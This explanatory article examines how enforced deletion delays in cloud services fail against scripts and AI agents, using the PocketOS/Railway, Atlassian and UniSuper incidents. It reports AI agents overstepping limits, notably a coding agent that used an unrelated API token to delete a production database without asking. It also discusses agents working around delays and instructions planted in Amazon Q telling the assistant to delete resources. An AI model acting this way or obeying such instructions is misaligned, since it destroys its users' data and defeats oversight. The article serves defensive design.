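# How enforced deletion delays fail against software agents

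## What is a deletion delay, and what does it depend on?

A deletion delay is an enforced wait between a request to delete data and the permanent loss of that data. Cloud providers and online services build in these waits because a completed deletion is very hard to undo, while cancelling one does little harm. During the wait, the resource is in pending deletion, and a person with the right permission can still restore it. The length of the wait is called the window, written *W* in formulas, and is typically 7 to 90 days.

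People used to make most deletion requests. Now attackers' scripts make them too, and so do agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions themselves, usually by running on a language model. A delay that works well against a tired administrator may work much less well against an agent or a script, because of how the delay works and because it depends on a few conditions that designers could once take for granted.

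Most deletion delays use soft delete, which hides or disables a resource but keeps it recoverable for a time. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes the usual arrangement. The service immediately marks the data as deleted, leaves it accessible only to administrative code, and destroys it after 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. The chapter also describes a further layer, "lazy deletion", in which the storage provider keeps data for up to a few weeks after an application has deleted it and lost all access to it.

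The delay ends with a purge, a permanent deletion after which the provider offers no recovery. The data may not be physically erased until later. According to Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions*, the material of a destroyed encryption key can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction time, but the customer cannot recover it.

Soft delete is a deletion delay only if something enforces the wait. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* describes permanent deletion as two operations, a delete and then a purge. A user with purge permission can run the purge early unless the owner has turned on a separate setting, purge protection.

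With most delays, the deletion also completes by default, meaning it goes ahead unless someone cancels it. If the owner is on holiday and nobody else cancels it, the data is deleted.

### How AWS deletes an encryption key

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) holds encryption keys for Amazon's cloud customers. Services can encrypt disks, databases and backups under a single key, and once that key is gone, every copy of the data is unreadable. Google Cloud uses the same effect to delete data on purpose, including data still in backups, and calls this cryptographic erasure.

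AWS does not let anyone delete a key immediately. The requester must schedule the deletion, with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default). AWS's *Schedule key deletion* explains that the web console shows how many of the selected keys were recently in use and when each was last used, and the requester then ticks a box to confirm. One pass through the console can cover many keys. A program that sends the request from the command line doesn't see these warnings. It receives only the key's identifier, its new state, the waiting period and the deletion date.

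Owners can put part of that check into the key's policy. In most regions, AWS has tracked each key's last use since 23 April 2026, so a policy can now block requests to delete any key used within a set period, such as the past year.

Once KMS accepts the request, the key enters the state "Pending deletion", and every attempt to encrypt or decrypt with it fails. Anything that still needs the key should break while recovery is possible, but some things keep working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running virtual server. The server's hardware obtained a working data key when the disk was first attached, and it continues to use that key to read and write. The failure appears only when someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. A production disk can run for months or years without calling KMS, far longer than any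 deletion window KMS permits.

KMS writes one log entry when someone schedules a key's deletion and another when it deletes the key. The scheduling entry, reproduced in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, identifies the user who made the request. The deletion entry, shown in AWS's *DeleteKey*, gives "AWS Internal" as the origin and appears too late to save the key, though it can help an investigation. KMS doesn't send either entry to anyone automatically, so customers who want an email when someone schedules a deletion have to set that up, and AWS publishes a pattern for doing so. They can also set an alarm for when a person or application tries to use a key that is pending deletion. According to AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion*, the alarm's email doesn't identify the key or the operation, so the recipient has to look both up in the log.

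Anyone with the permission can cancel the deletion until the waiting period ends. The key then becomes "Disabled", according to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*. Canceling saves the data, but the service isn't restored until someone enables the key.

If nobody cancels, KMS deletes the key, its aliases and its metadata up to 24 hours later than the requester specified. Everything encrypted under the key is lost with it, with narrow exceptions. An owner can recreate a deleted replica of a multi-Region key from its primary. An owner who imported the material of an asymmetric or HMAC key (types for public-key encryption, signatures and message authentication) and kept a copy can build an equivalent. A saved copy of the material for a symmetric encryption key does not make the data recoverable, because KMS binds each piece of encrypted data to the particular key object. KMS also keeps no record of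 how much data a key has encrypted, so the owner cannot use it to find out what was lost.

### The four conditions

A delay of this kind saves the data only if four things hold:

1. Coverage: every route to deletion passes through the delay.
2. Notice: a message reaches someone able to cancel while the deletion is still pending.
3. Time: that person has long enough to judge the request and cancel it.
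4. Clock: the requester cannot change the length of the wait.

Losing any one of them can be enough to lose the data.

A deletion delay can protect an object without protecting the larger object that contains it. In *Introducing delayed destruction for Secret Manager*, Viswanathan and Babenko (2024) describe a delay for individual versions of a secret, such as a password or certificate, stored in Google Cloud. They warn that an administrator can still delete the whole secret. The delay comes with an optional notification for on-call staff.

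Notice and time draw on the same budget. Suppose a message takes *n* days to reach someone, and that person needs *r* days to investigate and cancel. The data survives only if

*n* + *r* < *W*.

Suppose one running disk depends on a key, and the server next restarts ten days after the key's deletion is scheduled. With the default 30-day window, an alarm on attempted use goes off at *n* = 10, which leaves the team about 20 days. With a 7-day window, the key is deleted before the alarm can detect any attempt to use it. An email sent when the deletion was scheduled would have brought *n* close to zero in both cases.

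In practice, *n* depends heavily on the kind of loss. In Google's experience, the majority of account hijackings and data integrity problems are discovered within 60 days, and the company sees little reason to keep soft-deleted data longer than that. The longest window in KMS is half as long. The comparison is rough, because a disabled key usually causes errors quickly and a missing folder of old files may not. Google also reviewed 19 of its own data recovery efforts and found that the most challenging cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion that surfaced weeks to months after the faulty software was released.

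Providers have different rules for setting the length of the delay. KMS lets whoever requests a deletion choose any delay in the permitted range, unless a policy narrows that range. Google's key service sets the delay when someone creates the key. Microsoft sets it when someone creates the vault, and it can't be changed afterward.

### Why people were easier to delay

When a person requests a deletion, their ordinary behaviour helps the delay work. They have to find the resource and read a warning, and they may hesitate, so they schedule only a handful of deletions in an afternoon, which a colleague can check one by one. If a colleague cancels a deletion, the person who requested it will normally ask why or let the matter drop instead of requesting it again. Someone who deletes something by accident is also often the best placed to rescue it, because they remember the deletion when a report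 stops working two days later. An agent's session may have ended by then, and perhaps nobody else knew about the request. These are generalisations rather than measurements, but a window of a week or a month makes most sense if they are roughly true.

A software agent can delete files much faster than a person can. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an incident in which a coding agent allegedly destroyed a developer's work at about 466 files per second. A person who spent ten seconds on each file would need more than five days without sleep to delete as many. The incident is evidence only of the agent's speed, not of how a delay would have performed.

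Software caused trouble with deletion well before language models, so the assumption that a slow human requests each deletion was never entirely true. Google found that its most devastating sudden deletions happened when developers worked on deletion code they did not know well, especially code for batch jobs that process large amounts of data in one run. Google advised building soft delete into the storage interface so that new code could not easily bypass it.

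### Four kinds of requester

A mistaken agent requests deletion of the wrong target, but it is not working against the people who supervise it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to this kind of error (junctions are links that make one folder appear inside another). If someone notices the request and cancels it, the deletion is prevented unless the same faulty reasoning leads the agent to request it again.

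An agent may also treat the delay as an obstacle to its task. If it has been told to empty an account or bring a storage bill down to zero, a resource in pending deletion leaves the job unfinished. The agent has no hostile purpose, but it may look for a deletion route the delay doesn't cover or a way to shorten the wait. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports a related case in which the agent behind the PocketOS deletion later said it had been trying to clear a credential mismatch without asking anyone. No delay stood in that agent's way, and a model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence of the cause.

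NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines agent hijacking as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing it to take harmful actions. In July 2025 an attacker planted such instructions in the source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the insertion to 13 July and the public release to 17 July, and reports that the text told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that the code went out to users, but a syntax error kept it from running and it changed nothing in customers' systems. If the code had run, the assistant would have acted with each developer's permissions, and its logged requests could have looked like routine cleanup by the developer.

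An attacker with stolen credentials can delete data in bulk with a script, without using an agent. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a criminal group that gained full administrative control of a company's Azure cloud, copied the data out and deleted storage and backups in bulk. Some protections blocked the group at first, but it removed a number of them and continued. Where protections held, the group tried encrypting the data and then deleted the encryption key. The victim could still recover the key because soft delete retains deleted keys for 90 days by default. The group's administrative account could remove several locks but could not disable soft delete, because Azure does not allow anyone to disable it on a vault that has it.

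Providers indicate fairly clearly that they had in mind people who delete things by mistake. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* presents soft delete as a guard against accidental deletion and compares it to a recycle bin. AWS refers to accidental key deletion, and Google Cloud to data marked for deletion by accident or error. A mistaken agent fits that description well, except that it can act faster and make more requests than a person.

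Google's texts also cover attackers. The handbook gives hijackers who empty a user's account as one reason for soft delete, and Viswanathan and Babenko mention malicious attacks as well as accidents. The delay is therefore partly designed to protect against an attacker with stolen credentials, though Viswanathan and Babenko add that it is not a complete defence unless few people have administrator access.

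An agent that works around a delay to finish its task is neither acting by accident nor attacking anyone. A hijacked agent may be much harder to notice than a hijacked account. The owner of a hijacked mailbox tends to find out, because mail is missing or the password no longer works. A developer whose agent has picked up planted instructions can still log in as usual, and may see nothing wrong until the delay has ended.

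## Does the delay cover every way of deleting?

A delay fails the coverage condition when something can be deleted without waiting for it. People usually delete things through a web page, while scripts and agents usually send requests through an API, the interface one program uses to control another. A provider can build a delay into the web page and leave it out of the API. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, had this gap in April 2026, when an AI agent deleted a customer's database.

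### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers relied on. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the token to send Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the database was gone, apparently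 along with its backups.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab says the API deleted the volume immediately. The same request from Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their resources, would have started a 48-hour wait.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, but concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. These tokens limit where a program can act, and Abdelwahab does not describe one that could manage domains but not delete volumes. A token confined to staging would probably have stopped the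 request, but one for managing the company's live domains might have covered production anyway.

Railway staff already knew that the delay did not cover deletions through the API. Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour wait for deleted projects after customers kept asking it to restore projects they had deleted by mistake. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one through the API and asked Railway to restore it. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway queued dashboard deletions and emailed customers a link to restore the volume, but it did neither for API deletions. The API's documentation, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, also described the deletion as permanent, but the agent wrote afterwards that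 it had not read Railway's documentation on volumes.

### How the data came back

Published accounts of the outcome differ, mostly because they date from different times. Crane wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had sent a message saying the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data.

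Some summaries still reflect the first account. The AI-generated entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure appears to be based on when Crane wrote, not on a measured end to the outage. The data was still lost at that point but was later recovered.

The accounts of the backups are harder to reconcile. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. According to Abdelwahab, the API request set off a cascading delete, which spreads from an object to everything that belongs to it, and this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't state which copy Railway used.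 A later reply to docrocket-mad in the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* mentions a snapshot.

PocketOS had no usable recent backup of its own, but Railway had one. That backup was not a deletion delay, because it had no stated recovery window and no restore button, and for at least a day Railway did not know whether it would work.

### What Railway repaired and what remained

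Railway announced the main repair in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May. Volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard do. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. The repair appears to work, since in August 2026 Railway told a customer who had deleted a volume through the API and the command line that the volume was in its 48-hour window.

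It is less clear whether the delay covers deleting a whole project from the command line. On 18 June 2026, whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, reported losing a live project this way while clearing out empty duplicates. Railway replied that deletions from the command line and the API took effect at once, and that only dashboard deletions were delayed. But in the source code of Railway's command-line tool from the same month, the delete command sends a request to schedule the deletion, and a note for people writing automation describes the deletion as scheduled. Railway's manual page for the command still describes it as permanent. The customer may have been using an older version of the tool, or the support reply may have been out of date. Until Railway clarifies this, its customers should assume that command-line project deletion has no delay, or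 test it on a project they don't need.

Railway's customers have also lost data in ways that the repair doesn't affect:

- Wiping a volume empties it without deleting it. A customer who had replaced a database volume in May 2026 learned, in the reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period and a wiped one has none. Wiping also deletes all of the volume's backups, according to Railway's *Backups*.
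- A command inside the database can erase the data while the volume stays intact. This happened to docrocket-mad, who asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The answer was that Railway's safeguards cover the loss of a volume, and here Railway's systems had seen only a valid command from the customer.
- An account can lapse. Railway removed two volumes after a subscription ended, as santiago-restrepo (2026), in *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*, found on returning months later. Nobody had asked for a deletion, which is also true of data that expires on a schedule.

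Wiping the volume and clearing the tables are the ways of deleting that matter most for agents. An agent trying to repair a database may well do either, because both look milder than deleting the volume.

### Atlassian's outage of April 2022

Ordinary scripts caused the same kind of loss before AI agents were common. Atlassian sells workplace software such as Jira and Confluence, and keeps customers' products and data in "sites". Atlassian (2022) reviewed in detail how one of its own scripts deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

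The script was meant to remove an old add-on called Insight. The team that requested the removal gave the team running the script the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the add-on. The deletion API accepted both kinds and did not warn which kind it had received. Reviewers had checked which API the script called and how, but not the list of identifiers. A test in staging could not reveal the mistake, because those identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites went well because its list dated from before the mix-up.

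On 5 April the script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC and deleted about 38 sites a minute. A delay existed, but the script did not use it because someone had run it in the mode that deleted data permanently. Sri Viswanath, then Atlassian's chief technology officer, explained a week later that the script had another mode that marked data for deletion, and that Atlassian kept the permanent mode for compliance reasons.

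The first customer complained at 07:46, while the script was still running. Atlassian's monitoring had raised no alarm because the sites had gone through a standard deletion workflow. By 08:53, 75 minutes after the first deletion, staff had connected the complaint to the script. A delay of even one day would have left them plenty of time to cancel the deletions.

Recovery took up to 14 days instead. Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but it had no way to restore hundreds of sites at once. Its first method created a new site for each lost one. The new sites had new identifiers, so staff had to correct every record that contained an old one. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A second method restored the original records and identifiers, which removed more than half of those steps and cut the time to about 12 hours per site. Soft delete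 has the same advantage because it keeps the identifiers and links in place.

The script also deleted customers' contact details and the site addresses that Atlassian's support form required, so many customers could not file a ticket and Atlassian could not reach them. A deletion delay with email notice would fail the same way if the email addresses were stored in the data being deleted. Atlassian has since set up a way to recover key contacts when a site's own data is missing.

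Atlassian promised to make soft delete universal and to block any deletion of customer data that had not gone through soft delete first. It immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. In its first progress report, Atlassian said it had designed delayed deletion for sites and products and begun to implement it. It had also removed the ability to delete sites from internal services that didn't need it, while keeping it for those that did, such as customer support. But it now promised to strengthen controls rather than to block every other deletion.

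A second report, published before the end of 2022, described a planned Atlassian feature called Site Delayed Deletion. It would suspend a deleted site for 14 days and show administrators a warning in their control panel, and they could ask for the site back. The feature was still "upcoming", and it covered only sites and their products, not the "all systems" of the original promise. Atlassian had already reduced the number of services with the power to delete, which may be more useful against agents because it removes some ways of deleting altogether.

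### Why providers keep immediate deletion

Atlassian's permanent mode existed for cases where data has to be erased for legal reasons. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data "without undue delay", and the company normally has a month to tell them what it has done. A 48-hour or 14-day window fits within that month, but a 90-day window may not, so a provider with long windows needs some way to purge data early. These requests rarely need an answer within minutes, so a few trained people can handle them, and scripts don't need permission to purge.

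Cost is a more common motive. On some hosts, customers stop paying for a disk by permanently deleting it, as Akamai's *Delete a volume* and DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* describe. Charges can continue after a soft delete. Roboflow, which hosts image datasets and models, keeps deleted items in a trash folder for 30 days. According to Roboflow's *Trash*, these items count toward the customer's storage limit until they expire or someone purges them. An agent told to free up storage therefore has a reason to purge them.

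A provider can remove the financial reason to purge early by not charging during the delay. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, billing stops immediately when a customer shuts down a project, though the project stays recoverable for 30 days.

### When a deleted resource keeps its name

Many resources need a unique name. If a resource in pending deletion keeps its name, nobody can create a replacement under that name until the delay ends. A person can wait or choose another name, but an automated tool often has the name written into its configuration. Its attempt to create the replacement then fails, and purging the old resource is the quickest way to clear the error.

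AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and other credentials, waits 30 days by default before permanently deleting a secret, though the caller can choose any window from 7 to 30 days. During the wait, nobody can create a new secret with the same name. The caller can also delete a secret with no recovery window. This is useful for a test script that creates and deletes the same secret many times a day, but dangerous if an agent gets used to it and does the same in production.

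Azure Key Vault names are unique across all of Azure, and a deleted vault keeps its name until it is purged. The Azure plug-in for Terraform, a widely used tool that builds cloud resources from a written description, has long purged key vaults by default when Terraform destroys them. A team can therefore have a 90-day soft delete and lose it on every routine run without anyone deciding to. The purge fails if the owner has turned on purge protection. It is also largely unnecessary, because by default the plug-in restores a soft-deleted vault that has the name Terraform wants instead of creating a new one. Teams should switch off the purge, keep the restore, and check both settings in their version, since defaults can change.

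Releasing the name immediately causes a different problem. After losing the project in June, whoszsubham created a placeholder with the same name and web address to show visitors a maintenance page. The customer then had to ask whether the placeholder would interfere with restoring the original. Providers can avoid both problems by giving each resource a permanent internal identifier and treating the name as a label. The replacement can then take the name, and the provider can still restore the deleted resource under a different one.

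Tools can also try to force a purge because the deletion seems to have failed. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) describes trying to remove one volume through the API, Railway's built-in agent, the command line and several other routes. Each reported success, but the volume stayed in the list. It was pending deletion the whole time, and Railway replied that nobody could shorten the window. In a similar thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the volume cost about two cents a month, and the success message did not mention the 48-hour delay. An agent would have good reason to keep trying in either case, and would probably have found any route that purged the volume. If the reply gives the state "pending deletion" and the purge date, as AWS's does for encryption keys, a program can tell that its work is finished.

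### Building a delay that covers every route

The most reliable repair follows Google's advice on soft delete and puts the delay in the storage layer, below the dashboard, the API and the command line. In storage systems covered by Lenovo's *Protection against accidental volume deletion*, a request to delete a volume moves it to a recovery queue, where it stays for at least 12 hours by default. Someone who deletes a volume on a Friday evening may still lose it before Monday, but the wait applies no matter which tool sent the request. Railway, by contrast, had one way of deleting with a delay and an older one without, and the older one stayed available to any program with a token.

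A delay in the storage layer protects only against operations that the storage layer handles as deletions. Clearing a database table reaches the disk as an ordinary write, so the delay doesn't apply. To undo that, owners need a record of changes that lets them return the database to an earlier moment. Railway offers this as an option, and Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says it can go back roughly four weeks. Owners have to turn it on beforehand, because it can't restore the database to any point before its first backup. Wiping a volume should count as a deletion and have the same delay.

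Backups need a delay of their own. If deleting a volume also deletes its backups, the backups protect against a corrupted file but not against an agent that deletes the volume. The delay for the backups should be at least as long as the delay for the data, and should start no earlier. AWS's *Recover deleted EBS volumes, EBS snapshots, and EBS-backed AMIs with Recycle Bin* describes a recycle bin that holds deleted disks, the snapshots taken from them and the machine images built on them. Even with a delay, the data and its backups are lost if nobody notices the deletion in time. Railway's guide advises customers to keep a separate copy outside the project, because only that copy survives once a deletion is complete. The agent's credentials should not give access to that copy. In the PocketOS case, one token gave access to both the database and its backups.

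The remaining step is to stop agents from purging what they delete. Roboflow added soft delete for projects, dataset versions and workflows in May 2026, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026). A program can move items to the trash and restore them, but only a person using the web application can permanently delete them, a restriction Roboflow explains by citing the risk of a stray script. Its tools for AI agents can likewise list and restore items in the trash but not purge them.

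Restricting purges to a web page gives limited protection, because some agents can operate a browser with their user's login. A separate purge permission, like Azure's, is better because it applies however the purge is requested, and an owner can withhold it from an agent that is allowed to delete. In AWS Secrets Manager, immediate deletion is an option on the ordinary delete request, so owners need a policy that blocks any request that uses this option.

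Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message or an email to a person. An "are you sure?" prompt doesn't meet that standard. Railway's command-line tool has a setting that lets a script skip the prompt, but it still requires a two-factor code if the account uses one. For a purge, that code should go to a device the agent can't access.

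## What happens when data expires instead of being deleted?

Many systems remove data without a deletion request once it reaches a set age or date. The rule that sets this limit is called a time to live (TTL). Companies use TTLs for logs, login sessions and old backups, which would otherwise pile up and cost money.

A time-to-live (TTL) rule can destroy as much data as a deletion request, but a deletion delay usually doesn't apply to it. The rule specifies an age or a date, and perhaps a folder, rather than individual objects, so a single change to it can remove millions of objects, including some created after the change. The storage service removes the data itself, perhaps months later, so there is no deletion request to trigger the delay. The data stays live until the service removes it, so it never enters a pending-deletion state.

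An agent could easily use a TTL rule without meaning to avoid a safeguard. AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon S3 Lifecycle issues* recommends expiry rules for emptying a store of millions of objects, and an agent given that task might well follow the advice.

### How long people have to notice

Amazon S3 stores files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. An S3 lifecycle rule can expire objects a set number of days after their creation. According to AWS's *Setting an S3 Lifecycle configuration on a bucket*, a new rule applies to existing objects as well as later ones, and S3 may immediately start removing any that are past the age limit.

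The wait therefore depends on how old the data already is. If a new rule removes objects at age *A*, and an object is *a* days old when someone sets the rule, the time left to save it is roughly

*T* = max(0, *A* − *a*).

Suppose a company makes one backup a day and keeps each for 365 days. If an agent shortens the period to 30 days to save money, about 335 of the 365 backups become eligible for removal at once. The 30 most recent backups expire over the next month.

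S3 can take days or weeks to remove an object after it becomes eligible for expiration. If someone disables the expiration rule during that time, S3 takes the remaining objects off its queue and keeps them. This delay has probably rescued some data, but nobody can rely on it because S3 doesn't guarantee a minimum delay.

### S3, DynamoDB and imported encryption keys

Expiry works differently in different AWS services:

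| | S3 lifecycle rule | DynamoDB TTL | Imported KMS key material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can set it | Anyone with permission to edit the bucket's lifecycle rules | An administrator turns it on for a table, then any program that writes items sets their dates | Whoever imports the material |
| When removal happens | Immediately to weeks after an object reaches the age limit | Usually within a few days of the date | On the date, at most 365 days after import |
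| What is recoverable | Earlier versions, if versioning was already on | The table as it stood at any second in the past 1 to 35 days, if point-in-time recovery was on | All the data, if the owner kept a copy of the material |

S3 permanently deletes expired objects unless the owner turned on versioning, a setting that keeps old copies of replaced or deleted objects, before the objects became eligible to expire. With versioning on, AWS's *Expiring objects* explains, S3 places a "delete marker" over the object and keeps the previous version, which the owner can restore. A separate rule can remove the old versions too, and the owner can then recover them only from another copy, such as a backup or a replica in another bucket.

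An S3 bucket's lifecycle rules keep removing expired objects even if the bucket's policy denies every action to everyone, because S3 removes the objects itself. An agent without permission to delete objects can therefore still cause their deletion if it can edit the rules, so owners need to restrict both permissions.

DynamoDB is a database service that stores data as items in tables. To turn on time to live (TTL), an administrator names the field that holds each item's expiry date. After that, an ordinary write can set an item's date. According to AWS's *Computing time to live (TTL) in DynamoDB*, that date can be as little as five minutes away.

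An agent could easily name the wrong field as the expiry time. If it chose a field that stores each item's creation time in the format DynamoDB expects, every item created in the past five years would already have expired. DynamoDB ignores expiry dates more than five years in the past. This also protects items when a program makes the common error of writing zero for a missing date, since zero means 1 January 1970.

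DynamoDB typically takes two days to delete expired items according to AWS's *UpdateTimeToLive*, or a few days according to AWS re:Post's *Why aren't the items with expired Time to Live deleted*, an article on AWS's help site. Both describe the deletion as best effort. AWS's *Working with expired items and time to live (TTL)* refers to items in this interval as "pending deletion", but the interval has no guaranteed length. Programs can still read and change the items until a background process deletes them, which could happen at any moment.

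Owners can recover expired items by restoring the table to an earlier moment. They can set each table's recovery period to between 1 and 35 days (AWS, *Amazon DynamoDB now supports configurable point-in-time-recovery periods*, 2025), so a loss that nobody notices for six weeks is permanent unless another copy exists. TTL is not configured on a restored table, so the recovered items don't immediately expire again.

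Encryption keys can also expire, but only if the customer created the key material (the secret value used to encrypt data) outside AWS and imported it into KMS. AWS's *Step 4*, a guide to importing key material, sets no minimum time before expiry, whereas deleting a whole key takes at least seven days. On the expiry date, KMS deletes the material, and data encrypted under the key becomes inaccessible until the owner reimports the same material from a saved copy. Reimporting works because KMS keeps the key object, which a full key deletion removes.

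If the owner has no copy, expired data is lost. AWS's *Protecting imported key material* says the customer is responsible for keeping one. It also warns that a symmetric key can have several pieces of material and stops working when any one of those in use expires. Material that KMS generates can't expire, so customers with no reason to import keys can avoid this risk.

### How UniSuper lost a private cloud

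In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted part of the computer systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, because of an expiry date that nobody knew about. UniSuper had replaced two data centres in Melbourne with private clouds, sets of virtual servers that Google ran for UniSuper alone.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's operators set up one of these private clouds. UniSuper had specific needs for where its capacity was placed, so the operators used an internal tool instead of the normal process and left one field blank. Because of the blank field, the system gave the private cloud a fixed term of one year, a default the operators didn't know about. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

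UniSuper received no warning because it hadn't requested the deletion. Google notifies customers before carrying out deletions they request. Google's operators had followed its control procedures, but its internal checks did not catch the mistake.

UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. The private cloud ran across two zones, which helps when equipment fails in one, but the deletion affected both. Backups in Google Cloud Storage survived, even though they were in the same region. Staff from both companies worked around the clock for several days to restore the systems, using those backups and third-party backup software.

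Google had already retired the internal tool in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion, but the date the tool had set still applied. After the accident, Google corrected the system behaviour and manually reviewed every other private cloud of this type. Any organisation that fixes a faulty expiry rule should also check for wrong dates the rule has already set.

The accident shows that a long wait before deletion doesn't protect data if nobody knows the deletion is coming. UniSuper's private cloud existed for a year with a deletion date set, about four times as long as a 90-day window. That was plenty of time to cancel, but Google's system notified customers only of deletions they had requested.

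The accident is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. Nobody chose the date, as an attacker would, or tried to hide it. No agent was involved, and the setting was in a tool that only Google's staff used. The accident also doesn't show how often attackers set expiry dates to destroy data, or whether an alert would stop them. Security companies do prepare for such attacks. Elastic's *AWS S3 Bucket Expiration Lifecycle Configuration Added* (2024), an alert for new expiry rules, cites an entry called "Lifecycle-Triggered Deletion" in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

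Agents could easily repeat the blank-field mistake, because programs often omit settings that look optional. KMS handles a missing date more safely. Imported key material expires by default, but AWS's *validTo* requires an expiry date in that case, so a request without one should fail, and the customer finds out immediately.

### What the logs record

CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests to its services, doesn't show when an S3 lifecycle rule removes an object. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* explains that CloudTrail captures requests made to S3's external endpoints, while S3 removes expired objects through internal ones. An investigator who searches CloudTrail for the deletion of a missing object may find nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody deleted it.

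S3's server access logs do record lifecycle removals, but they are slower and less reliable than CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, server access logs arrive within a few hours, while CloudTrail delivers object-level entries every five minutes. AWS doesn't promise that the server access logs are complete. AWS re:Post notes that they also cover only events after the owner turned them on, so an owner can't turn them on after a loss to find out what happened.

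S3 can also send a notification when a rule expires an object, but the owner has to subscribe to that type specifically. An answer in AWS re:Post's *What S3 event notifications to watch for all object creation and deletions?* explains that the ordinary notifications for removed objects don't include expiry. A team subscribed only to those would not be notified if a rule emptied its bucket.

According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail logs changes to lifecycle rules by default as bucket-level actions, but the default history covers only the last 90 days. If a rule had a one-year term like UniSuper's, the entry showing who set it could disappear from that history long before the first object expired. Owners who use long terms need to keep their own copy of the log.

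The other two services provide more of a record. CloudTrail records when KMS deletes expired key material. DynamoDB can publish a stream of every change to a table, and AWS's *DynamoDB Streams and Time to Live* shows that TTL deletions appear there under the service's name. That entry distinguishes expiry from an ordinary deletion, but it doesn't identify who set the expiry date.

Some older advice about batch deletions is now wrong. One S3 request can delete up to 1,000 objects. According to an older answer in AWS re:Post's *Why is the object name missing in CloudTrail logs*, CloudTrail records such a request without the objects' names because a long list could exceed the maximum size of an entry. The answer cites AWS's comparison table.

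This changed in June 2025, when AWS (2025) announced that CloudTrail would add a separate entry for each object in a batch. The same table now lists the names of batch-deleted objects as available in both logs. Customers get these entries only if they turn on object-level logging, which is off by default and costs extra, and don't filter the entries out.

### Making expiry as safe as deletion

Owners should treat any change that shortens retention as a deletion of everything it affects. Such changes include new expiry rules, lower age limits, wider filters and earlier expiry dates for keys.

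Shortening a DynamoDB table's recovery period makes any backups outside the new period unrecoverable at once, according to AWS's *Enable point-in-time recovery in DynamoDB*. Deleting the whole table is safer in this respect, because DynamoDB keeps a final snapshot for 35 days if point-in-time recovery was on. An agent that needs approval to delete a table should also need approval to shorten the table's recovery period.

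Reviewers need to see what a change would remove before they approve it. For S3, a script can use a list of the bucket's objects to work out how many a new rule would make eligible for expiration, how large they are and how soon S3 could remove them. The script should compare the complete old and new configurations, because S3 replaces the whole configuration when someone adds a rule through the API.

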